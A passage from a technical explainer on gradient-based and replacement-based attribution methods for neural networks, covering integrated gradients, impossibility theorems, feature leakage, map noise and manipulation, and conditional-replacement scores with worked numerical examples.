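Here α is the fraction of the line already covered. In the ReLU example with b = 0 and x = 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

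In the tanh example, with the alternative token as the baseline, the attribution is 1.99, which again equals the actual change. The two are always equal for a function of one variable, because integrating a derivative gives the difference between the endpoints. With several positions, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the derivative at *m* evenly spaced points. For the tanh example, two points give 3.03, four give 2.06 and eight give 1.99. If the attributions don't add up to f(x) − f(b), as completeness requires, *m* is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The method therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a single gradient.

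Some evidence suggests that the extra computation helps. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* reports that, in tests on 150 photographs, blacking out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels lowered the classifier's score more when integrated gradients ranked the pixels than when the plain gradient did. The researchers acknowledge that the altered images were often unnatural, which could itself lower the score. Integrated gradients also exposed a design fault in a chemistry network. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms, and Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to how the network combined information about atoms and pairs of atoms.

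The evidence from language models is less favourable to integrated gradients. In token-removal tests by Liu and colleagues, the best score from a single backward pass usually outperformed it.

### What the baseline and the path decide

Integrated gradients explain the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, so the explanation depends on the baseline. A position whose value equals its baseline value always gets zero, because its attribution is multiplied by xᵢ − bᵢ. For the three-bit model at (1, 1, 1), the baseline (0, 0, 0) correctly gives (1, 0, 1), but the baseline (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 0, 1) and misses x1. With a black image as the baseline, no black pixel can receive credit, even if the network recognises an object by its black parts.

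Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. For text, they use all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no real token. They justify this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. This supports treating zero as "unimportant", but it doesn't show how the network behaves when every embedding is zero.

The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Another example from Sundararajan and colleagues is the function min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line, x1 is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to x1 and nothing to x2. Moving the inputs one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders attributes ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.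 But setting x2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the output does depend on x2, and the straight-line result is a miss if the goal is to find functional dependence.

Most points on the path are also off-distribution inputs. In the tanh example, about 91% of the attribution comes from the middle half of the line, where no token lies. The endpoints fix the total attribution, so this does no harm with one position. With several positions, how the total is divided among them depends on the network's behaviour between the endpoints.

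The functions x1·x2 and x1²·x2, for example, give the same output for every pair of bits. But integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) give attributions of (½, ½) for the first function and (⅔, ⅓) for the second. If real inputs are always bits, this difference doesn't reflect any difference in the functions' outputs on real inputs.

In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) observed that saturation also adds noise to integrated gradients, because the average includes noisy derivatives from stretches of the path where the output is flat. They multiply each derivative by the slope of the output along the path, so that flat stretches count for little. On three image classifiers, their method outperformed ordinary integrated gradients and three other variants in tests that insert or delete pixels in order of rank.

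In the ReLU example, however, the weighting gives an attribution of 2 when the output changes by 1, so it doesn't satisfy completeness, although Walker and colleagues claim that it does. It can also miss inputs that the plain gradient detects. For x1 − x2 on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the effects of the two inputs cancel at every point, so the slope of the output along the line is zero and both inputs get an attribution of zero, whereas the plain gradient is (1, −1).

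### Why one map can't report both the slope and the total

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that such trade-offs are unavoidable. They consider piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU networks. Within each piece the output is w·x + c, where w is the gradient and c is a constant. A saliency map has weak dependence on inputs if it stays the same throughout a piece, as the gradient does. They define completeness more loosely than above, requiring only that the map and the input determine the output, or its difference from the output at a baseline.

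They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1 and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The function responds three times as strongly to x1 as to x2 at all three inputs. Integrated gradients still rank x2 first at (1.5, 1.5) because most of the path to that point lies in the other piece.

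No map can have both properties in general. With D input positions, a linear piece has D slopes and one constant, but the map has only D numbers, so two different pieces must share a map. The map is the same throughout each piece, while the two outputs differ somewhere, so nobody can recover both outputs from it. In the ReLU example, the function equals 1 around x = 2 and its map there is 0, but a function that equals 5 there has the same map.

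This parameter count assumes that the map varies continuously with its parameters. Otherwise a map could store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits, though no practical method does this. Srinivas and Fleuret also note that the conflict disappears if the network has no constant terms, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same piece, where the constant cancels.

The "full gradient" solves this by assigning credit to the network's constants as well as to its inputs. For a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1 and x = 2, it gives 1 to a and 0 to both b and x. These scores add up to the network's output and stay the same throughout the linear piece. But because x gets a score of 0, an analyst who wants to know which inputs matter will still miss it. For that purpose it is more useful to compute the gradient and integrated gradients separately, and the proof doesn't rule out reporting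 both.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger result about what anyone can infer from integrated gradients and similar methods. The result applies to a user who wants to know how the output changes when the value at one input position varies within a window around its current value. Such a user might ask whether raising an applicant's income would raise the predicted chance of getting a loan, or change the prediction at all.

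The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline, which can be one input or a distribution. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each position, each position gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients meet both conditions. So does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a position over all subsets of the others.

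The four one-variable models below illustrate the theorem. Each is linear between its listed values. The input is x = 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | f(0) | f(1.5) | f(2) | f(2.5) | Attribution | Derivative at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Between 1.5 and 2.5, model A is flat, B rises and C falls, but all three must have the same attribution to satisfy completeness. Models B and D are identical in this range but have different attributions because they differ at the baseline. Model D's attribution is zero even though any small change in x changes the output.

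Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any behaviour in the window and any attribution value. When the input has many positions, they build a model that depends only on the position in question. Linearity then reduces the problem to one variable, and completeness fixes the attribution. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the window, where the function can be adjusted. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that have the chosen behaviour inside the window and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent these functions.

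Suppose a user applies a rule to the attribution to decide whether the output responds to small changes. A and B have the same attribution, so the rule must treat them alike. If the user declares a response 90% of the time under this rule, they are right about B 90% of the time and about A only 10%. A user who ignored the model and declared a response at random 90% of the time would do equally well.

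This is a worst-case result, since it requires the rule to work for every model in the class. Attributions could still be reliable for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and compared the resulting changes in the output with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all of the experiments. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

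These experiments show that integrated gradients are a poor guide to the effects of small input changes in the networks tested. They don't test the problem that integrated gradients were meant to solve, because a window of 10% may lie entirely within a saturated region. An attribution of 1 for model A correctly indicates that the output differs between x = 0 and x = 2, but it doesn't describe how the output behaves near x = 2.

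The theorem is about what a user can learn from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, but later papers have misdescribed it. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that it proves completeness and linearity can't coexist, although integrated gradients satisfy both.

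Caraker and colleagues prove that when two columns are interchangeable and strongly correlated, retraining the same model with a new random seed can reverse the columns' ranking up to half the time.

### What a zero gradient can still establish

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that for sufficiently small changes, the gradient is reliable where complete and linear methods fail. For any one differentiable model, the derivative describes the response within a small enough window. Their formal statement goes further and uses the same window for all models, which can't work for a rich class of models. A function can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beside it, yet have the same gradient at the input as a constant function.

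*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this weakness. It calls an explanation informative if the explanation and the prediction together leave a less flexible set of candidate functions than the prediction alone. Flexibility is measured by how well the functions can fit random labels. Gradients are not informative over the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, because one can change any function that fits the labels in a tiny region around the input so that its gradient matches the explanation and its values at the labelled points stay the same.

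A non-zero derivative shows that the output depends on the position, however complicated the function is. Their conclusion that such explanations provide no tangible information for complex models is therefore too strong for the question of dependence. Their result matters when the derivative is zero, which rules out very little unless one knows more about the function.

A limit on curvature would help. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative for functions whose slopes and curvature are small. If the derivative is zero and the second derivative never exceeds K in size, a step of length h changes the output by at most ½·K·h². With K = 0.1 and a step of 2, this bound is 0.2. For tanh(3e), K is about 6.9 and the same step gives a bound of 13.9, which is useless because the output can't change by more than 2. Gradients are also informative if the developer can vouch that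 the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

Without such a guarantee, the analyst can run the model on changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the analyst wants to detect any output change of at least 0.01 when the value at one position rises by up to 0.05. If such a change exists, the output must differ from the original over a stretch of input values at least 0.01 long, because it can't jump. A random trial from this range lands in that stretch at least one time in five, so eleven trials find the change more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of positions that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 trials for ten positions.

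## Inputs that the gradient wrongly highlights

A non-zero derivative means that a small change at a position would change the quantity the analyst differentiated, but not necessarily that the model's probabilities would change or that the position contributed to the prediction for this input. Analysts often draw both conclusions from a gradient map, and either can be false even when backpropagation has computed every derivative correctly.

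### A term shared by all the logits

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponentiated logit by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by the total. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the added amount can be any function g(x) of the input. Adding g(x) changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g without changing the probabilities for any input.

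Suppose a model has two classes, A with logit x1 + x3 and B with logit 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), the probability of A is 0.88. Adding c·x_j to both logits adds c to the derivative of each logit with respect to x_j. The table shows the result for two choices of c and j.

| Added to both logits | Gradient of A's logit | Gradient of A's logit minus B's | Gradient of A's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
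| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0.12, 0, 0.12) |
| 5·x2 | (1, 5, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0.12, 0, 0.12) |
| −x1 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0.12, 0, 0.12) |

With 5·x2 added, x2 gets the highest score, although it does not affect the probabilities. With −x1 added, the logit's gradient misses x1, although the prediction depends on it. The last two columns never change because g cancels in both. Subtracting one logit from the other removes g. The log-probability of A is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and both terms rise by g.

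The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does nothing to keep g small. Yet the logit gradients of ordinary image classifiers often highlight recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by treating the exponentiated logit of a class as an unnormalised probability density for images of that class. The logit's gradient is then the direction in which the image becomes more typical of the class, and the gradient looks sensible if the implied density resembles the real density of such images.

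To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer classifier whose implied densities matched the data better or worse. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients with the image's average value and measured the remaining accuracy. Gradients from the better-matched networks identified unimportant pixels more reliably. Even when the network being tested was the ordinary one, these gradients were a better guide than its own. This fits the hypothesis, but it also means that a map can score well on this kind of test by locating the object, whichever network produced the map.

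An analyst can cancel the shared term g by differentiating the difference between two logits, or by subtracting the average of all the logits from the chosen one before differentiating. Either method takes one backward pass. Srinivas and Fleuret's advice to avoid logit gradients entirely is therefore broader than their argument justifies. If the ranking of inputs changes a lot after the subtraction, a shared term produced much of the original map. Tests that blank out pixels and record one logit have the same problem, and for these tests Srinivas and Fleuret sensibly recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

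These remedies remove only shared terms. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that a tiny, rapid fluctuation in the loss can still change its gradient greatly. They add that the loss gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, so small disturbances can easily dominate it. Logit differences don't have this second problem.

### Feature leakage

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built BlockMNIST, a set of images in which they knew where the relevant pixels were. Each image stacks two square blocks in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a geometric pattern that is the same for both classes. The networks they trained classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged.

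The gradients still highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images with the digit always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They call the first result feature leakage because the gradient for one image highlights places where informative features appear in other images.

The derivatives are correct here. Half of the BlockMNIST images have the digit in the lower block, so the network has to respond to strokes there. Changing the pattern slightly towards a stroke can change the score, so the output functionally depends on that block. The mistake is to conclude that the pattern now in the block helped to produce this prediction. Shah and colleagues concede that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but most people use attribution to learn which parts of a given image mattered to the prediction.

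A simpler dataset from the same paper shows how leakage arises. Each input is ten numbers, all zero except one of the first five, which is +1 or −1. The class is the sign of that number. The sum x1 + … + x5 classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 at each of the first five positions and 0 at the other five. If x3 is 1, the gradient gives x1, x2, x4 and x5 the same score as x3, although all four are zero.

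Shah and colleagues prove that a much more flexible model, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units in the limit of infinite width, can behave the same way. According to an earlier theorem, if gradient descent converges on such a network, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which maximizes the lowest score that any example gets for its correct class. For this dataset, even with a little noise added, there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same non-zero size at every position that can hold the signal and is zero everywhere else. Other max-margin classifiers may have different gradients, so this doesn't prove that training must lead to leakage. But real networks with 10,000 hidden units also gave equal weight to all five positions.

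Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered slightly in the way that most harms its accuracy, removed the leakage in both datasets. In the ten-number dataset, Shah and colleagues allowed each number to change by up to 0.35. Shifting the first five numbers by that much against the correct class moves their sum by 1.75, which reverses its sign. A robust network therefore can't just add the numbers, but it could first apply a function to each number that is zero between −0.35 and 0.35 and has a slope of 1 outside that range, then add the results. When x3 is 1, the gradient of this network is 1 at x3 and 0 everywhere else.

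The cleaner map misses x1, although the output still depends on it. Setting x1 to −1 would cancel the contribution of x3, but the derivative with respect to x1 is now zero because of saturation. In this example, robustness makes the gradient better at finding the evidence that is present but worse at finding all the positions the network can respond to. Adversarial training also produces a different and usually less accurate network, so it can't help explain one already in use.

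Shah and colleagues also found leakage with integrated gradients, three other methods based on backpropagation, and occlusion, which covers small patches of the image and records the change in the output. All five highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. The occlusion result is compatible with the finding that blanking the whole pattern rarely changed the prediction, because covering a patch can change a score without changing the predicted class, and the edges of the patch can themselves resemble strokes.

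An analyst can check for leakage by replacing the whole highlighted region with something that normally appears there when the evidence is elsewhere. In BlockMNIST, this replacement is identical to the original pattern, so the output doesn't change and the region receives no attribution.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels matter. One test is to blank the highest-ranked pixels and measure how much accuracy falls, but it may fall just because the network wasn't trained on such images. Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain procedure addresses this by training a new network on the blanked images.

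Shah and colleagues' version, DiffROAR, trains two new networks, one on images that keep only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients and the other on images that keep only the k% with the smallest. The DiffROAR score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were more informative about the class.

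For networks with ordinary training, DiffROAR was positive on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but no higher than a random ranking would score on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. It was negative for k below about 40% on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets. With three other architectures at k = 20%, ordinary training gave scores of about −5, 2 and 1 points, while adversarial training gave about 15.

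A shared term in the logits can't explain the negative scores, because the gradient of the loss also produced them. But these scores are weaker evidence than the BlockMNIST results, because DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, and the original network may have ignored some informative pixels. The new network may also learn from the shape of the blanked area, which depends on the original network's prediction. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes both networks learn the same features, and that it is useless for highly redundant data. If every pixel reveals the class by itself, all rankings get the same score.

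### Noise within a network and between networks

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with large derivatives scattered over the background. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) notes that this noise can make irrelevant features look important. One source of the noise is a derivative that changes rapidly between neighbouring inputs, as with the tiny sine ripple in the section on Jacobians. For x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2) at x2 = 0, the derivative is 1 for x1 and 10 for x2.

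SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over *n* copies of the input, each with different random noise added:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the example, σ = 0.001 lowers the expected score of x2 only from 10 to 6.1, because the noise is too small to cover a full ripple. With σ = 0.01, the expected score is practically zero.

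With σ = 0.01, averaging over 50 copies still leaves a random error of about 1 in the score of x2, as large as the derivative of x1. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 5,000 copies, each with its own forward and backward pass. If σ is very large, the average describes the network's behaviour on off-distribution inputs. A quick check is to add slight noise to the input a few times and recompute the gradient each time. If the ranking changes while the output barely changes, the original ranking isn't reliable.

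Smoothing can't remove differences between networks that started from different random weights. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The copies were about equally accurate (87.4% to 89.1%). For each photograph, Woerl and colleagues computed the average gradient map and the standard deviation of each pixel's derivative across the networks. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the norm of the average map divided by the norm of the standard-deviation map.

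Suppose an image has a single pixel and three networks give it derivatives of 3, 1 and −1. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is 0.6. For the real photographs, this ratio averaged 0.59. The researchers also picked out pairs of networks to show how much the maps can vary. In a photograph of a golf ball, the areas highlighted by two networks barely overlapped.

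The table gives the ratios for several methods. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which makes its map stable but coarse. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Imagenette | ResNet-101, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
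| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

In further experiments with small networks, wider layers raised the ratio, while extra layers and nonlinear units lowered it. Starting every network from the same weights raised it only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training examples also contributes to the instability. The ratio for an image did not correlate with the quality of the prediction, so even a confident and correct prediction can have an unstable map.

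Woerl and colleagues reduce the random part of the maps by averaging them over many networks. This part shrinks by the square root of the number of networks, so it is about 5.5 times smaller with 30 networks and about 7 times smaller with 50. The method requires training 30 to 50 networks instead of one.

Whether averaging gradients across networks is worth doing depends on the question. Woerl and colleagues want to learn about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease, so they can treat differences between networks as noise, but those differences matter to someone auditing one particular network. Equally accurate networks can use different inputs, as the pair that computes x2 and ½·x1 + ½·x2 does, and averaging their gradients would describe neither. The ratios do show that one trained network's gradient highlighting a feature isn't enough to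 conclude that the feature matters in general.

Language models agreed more closely in the comparison by Maiorca and colleagues, but that comparison used the norm for each token, which is much coarser than a signed derivative for each pixel.

### Maps altered on purpose

Someone can exploit the same instability to produce a misleading map. The function max(x1, x2) equals 1.01 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, with many pieces, so a short step from one piece to the next barely changes the output but can change the gradient abruptly.

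Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used this to make the gradient maps of photographs resemble targets they had chosen. They adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to bring the map close to the target while keeping the output almost constant. For example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat through hardly visible changes to its pixels. They altered 100 photographs for each of six attribution methods, and the predicted class never changed.

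They explain this by the shape of the surface formed by inputs that share one output value. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction greatly. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for smooth networks, the change in direction is at most the surface's largest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along it. In a ReLU network the surface has kinks, where the curvature is infinite. But a fixed ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, each with one gradient, so Sarpong and Commey's statement that the resulting change in the map can be arbitrarily large can't be true of the network's gradient.

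To smooth out the kinks, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)), when they compute the map. Softplus curves gently when β is small and is close to ReLU when β is large. If we write max(x1, x2) as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and make this replacement with β = 1, the gradients at the two inputs are almost the same, (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025).

Replacing ReLU with softplus is closely related to SmoothGrad. The derivative of a ReLU is a step from 0 to 1, and averaging a step over random noise produces an S-shaped curve. For a single ReLU unit and a suitable noise distribution, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that this average is exactly the gradient of softplus. Softplus needs only one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Both methods made the maps much harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted the smoothed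 map directly. However, the softplus map is the gradient of a slightly different network, so an analyst should check that the two networks give similar outputs.

An organisation that controls the network can make the gradient misleading by altering the network instead of the input. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9·gender + 0.1·income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a column for taxes, which are always 0.4 times income, and adds 1000·(0.4·income − taxes) to the score. The new term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient for gender, income and taxes is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which suggests that the score depends almost entirely on income and taxes.

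The same thing is possible whenever the data fill only a thin part of the input space, as photographs do among all possible arrangements of pixels. If the data lie on a *d*-dimensional surface in a *D*-dimensional space, the network's outputs on the data determine its derivatives along the surface but not perpendicular to it. Anders and colleagues prove that, for any target map, some other function has the same outputs on all the data and a gradient that differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most *d*/*D*, after suitable scaling. For *d* = 30 and *D* = 3,000, the bound is 0.01.

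In one experiment, image classifiers were trained to match the outputs of an original network while producing attribution maps in the shape of the number 42. The accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the maps closely resembled the target, including on test images. A single altered network produced misleading maps with the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

This can matter even when nobody intends it. Ordinary training doesn't determine the perpendicular derivatives either, and Anders and colleagues suggest that the more or less random values of these derivatives account for some of the noise in gradient maps.

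Their check removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data surface. In the loan example, this gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both the original and the altered score, so gender ranks first again. Taxes get a small value even though the original score ignored them, because in the data they can't change unless income does. For real images, the surface is unknown and has to be estimated. Anders and colleagues used each image's nearest neighbours for two simple datasets. CIFAR-10 images were too sparse for that, so they trained another network to model the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. The projected maps resisted direct attacks better than ordinary ones, but the method still takes a lot of computation for large photographs.

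Later work has extended these attacks to other kinds of model. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted changes to the maps of models that match images with text, again with the predictions preserved. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) finds the same effect in detectors of fake audio, though some architectures were much easier to manipulate than others. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, includes resistance to altered weights among its measures.

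The bank's alteration left the derivative for gender at 0.9, which looks small only beside 1,000. An auditor could expose the discrimination by changing an applicant's gender while keeping income and taxes fixed. For a man with an income of 1, this change lowers the probability of a loan from 0.73 to 0.31, with or without the added term.

Replacing a value doesn't help if it breaks the link between the columns. Raising the same applicant's income from 1 to 2 without adjusting the taxes adds about 400 to the altered score, so income again appears to matter far more than gender. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack of this kind on SHAP and LIME, which both work by changing the input. A model can discriminate on real data and still appear fair under both methods, because they also run the model on combinations of values that never occur.

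## Running a conditional-replacement test

A conditional-replacement test replaces part of the input with many substitutes, each drawn at random from values that fit the rest of the input. By comparison, changing an applicant's gender while keeping income and taxes fixed tests only one substitute.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a position, or a group of positions, and keep all the others at their actual values.
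2. Draw K substitutes for the chosen position from its distribution given the kept ones.
3. Run the network on each of the K altered inputs.
4. Summarise how far the K outputs lie from the original output.
5. Put the original value back and repeat for the next position.

With N positions, this takes N × K forward passes, plus one for the original input.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, applied the procedure to image classifiers. They tested every 10-by-10-pixel window and, for each one, drew ten substitutes that fit the surrounding pixels. A pixel's score was the average score of all the windows that contained it. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 46,225 windows, so one map takes about 460,000 forward passes, whereas a gradient map takes a single backward pass. Computing the map for an image took 20 to 70 minutes on average, depending on the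 classifier.

Too few draws can hide a dependence. In the three-bit example, a substitute for x1 differs from the original only one time in ten. With K = 10, all ten draws match the original 35% of the time, and the analyst records a score of 0 for a position whose true score is 0.1. The standard error of the estimate is √(0.09/K), which is 0.095 for ten draws and 0.0095 for a thousand. Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference when they used more than ten draws per window, but most pixels lie in 100 windows, so the score for such a pixel pools about 1,000 draws.

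### Three ways to summarise the change

The squared difference is computed on one chosen output, such as the probability of one class. The KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after replacement, which suits a language model with many plausible next tokens. Both measures are nonnegative, so they don't show whether a position supports the prediction or counts against it.

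Zintgraf and colleagues use a signed summary, the weight of evidence, from earlier work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. They average the class probability over the K substitutes and compare this average, p̄, with the original probability p:

WE = log₂(p/(1 − p)) − log₂(p̄/(1 − p̄))

A positive value means the class becomes less likely when the position's actual value is unknown. A small correction keeps the logarithms finite when a probability is 0 or 1.

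The two-output model from the section on Jacobians shows how the summaries differ. Its logits are x1 + x3 for A and 2·x2 for B, so at (1, 1, 1) both outputs have probability ½. Setting x1 or x3 to 0 lowers the probability of A to 0.27, and setting x2 to 0 raises it to 0.88. The substitute is 0 with probability 0.1 for x1 and x2, and with probability 0.5 for x3.

| Position | Squared difference in A's probability | KL divergence | Weight of evidence for A |
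|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.005 | 0.011 | +0.13 |
| x2 | 0.015 | 0.033 | −0.22 |
| x3 | 0.027 | 0.055 | +0.68 |

All three summaries give the same ranking by size, but only the weight of evidence shows that x2 counts against A.

The signed summary can miss a position that the prediction depends on, because it averages the substitutes' probabilities before comparing them with the original. If the original probability is 0.5 and the substitutes give 0.1 and 0.9 equally often, the average is still 0.5 and the weight of evidence is 0, but the mean squared difference is 0.16. To detect dependence, an analyst should compute the squared difference or the KL divergence, and add the signed summary to learn the direction.

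The KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. The table puts the distribution after replacement first. In the opposite order, x3 would score 0.060 instead of 0.055.

As with gradients, the choice of output matters. When Zintgraf and colleagues made maps for the logits of three elephant species, the maps looked alike because similar features support all three. The maps for the softmax probabilities differed and showed that the network used the ears to tell the species apart.

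### Splitting the squared score

Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, show that the squared score is the sum of two easily understood quantities. Let y be the original output, Y the output after a random replacement, and m the mean of Y. Writing Y − y as (Y − m) + (m − y) and squaring gives

E(Y − y)² = E(Y − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(m − y)·E(Y − m).

The last term is zero because Y − m averages to zero. The score therefore equals the variance of the outputs after replacement, which Wang and colleagues call dispersion, plus the squared distance of the original output from their mean, which they call displacement. In the three-bit example at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 2:

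| Position | Outputs after replacement | Mean | Dispersion | Displacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 (90%), 1 (10%) | 1.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| x2 | 2 (always) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 2 (50%), 1 (50%) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At the rarer input (0, 1, 1), the output is 1. The dispersion for x1 is still 0.09, because the kept positions haven't changed, but the displacement rises to 0.81 and the score to 0.90. So x1's score in the same model is nine times as high when its value is unusual for its context. Averaged over the data, the dispersion and displacement are equal. When x2 and x3 are 1, x1 scores 0.10 nine times in ten and 0.90 one time in ten, which averages 0.18, twice the dispersion.

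Displacement on its own corresponds to leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which compares the model with one that doesn't receive the column. For squared error, the best such model predicts m. Averaged over the data, the full score is exactly twice the LOCO score computed with this best model, so the two methods rank columns identically, though they can disagree about a single input.

Wang and colleagues construct a case where this happens often. The output is x1, plus 20 if x2 is among its 2% most extreme values. Take an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.5. Replacing x2 raises the output by 20 one time in fifty, so its displacement is 0.16 and its dispersion is 7.84. For x1, displacement and dispersion are both 1. LOCO therefore ranks x1 first, while the full score ranks x2 first, with 8 for x2 and 2 for x1. The two rankings disagree for 67% of inputs. The full score is better for finding dependence,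 because displacement is zero whenever the original output equals the mean output after replacement, however much the outputs vary.

The KL divergence splits the same way if the distribution after replacement is its first argument, but the two parts may then have different averages.

### How accurately the score can be estimated

The definition assumes that the substitutes come from the true conditional distribution, which an analyst usually has to estimate. To measure the resulting error, Wang and colleagues simulated five datasets for which they could calculate the exact score of x1. Each dataset had 5,000 rows, and the researchers drew 1,000 substitutes per row.

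In the first dataset, all the columns are independent, and the output is x1 when x3 is positive and x2 otherwise. In the next three, the output is x1. In the second dataset, x1 has a correlation of 0.9 with x2. In the third, the spread of x1 grows with the size of x2. In the fourth, the mean of x1 is 2 or −2, depending on whether x2 and x3 have different signs. The last dataset is the one with extreme values described above.

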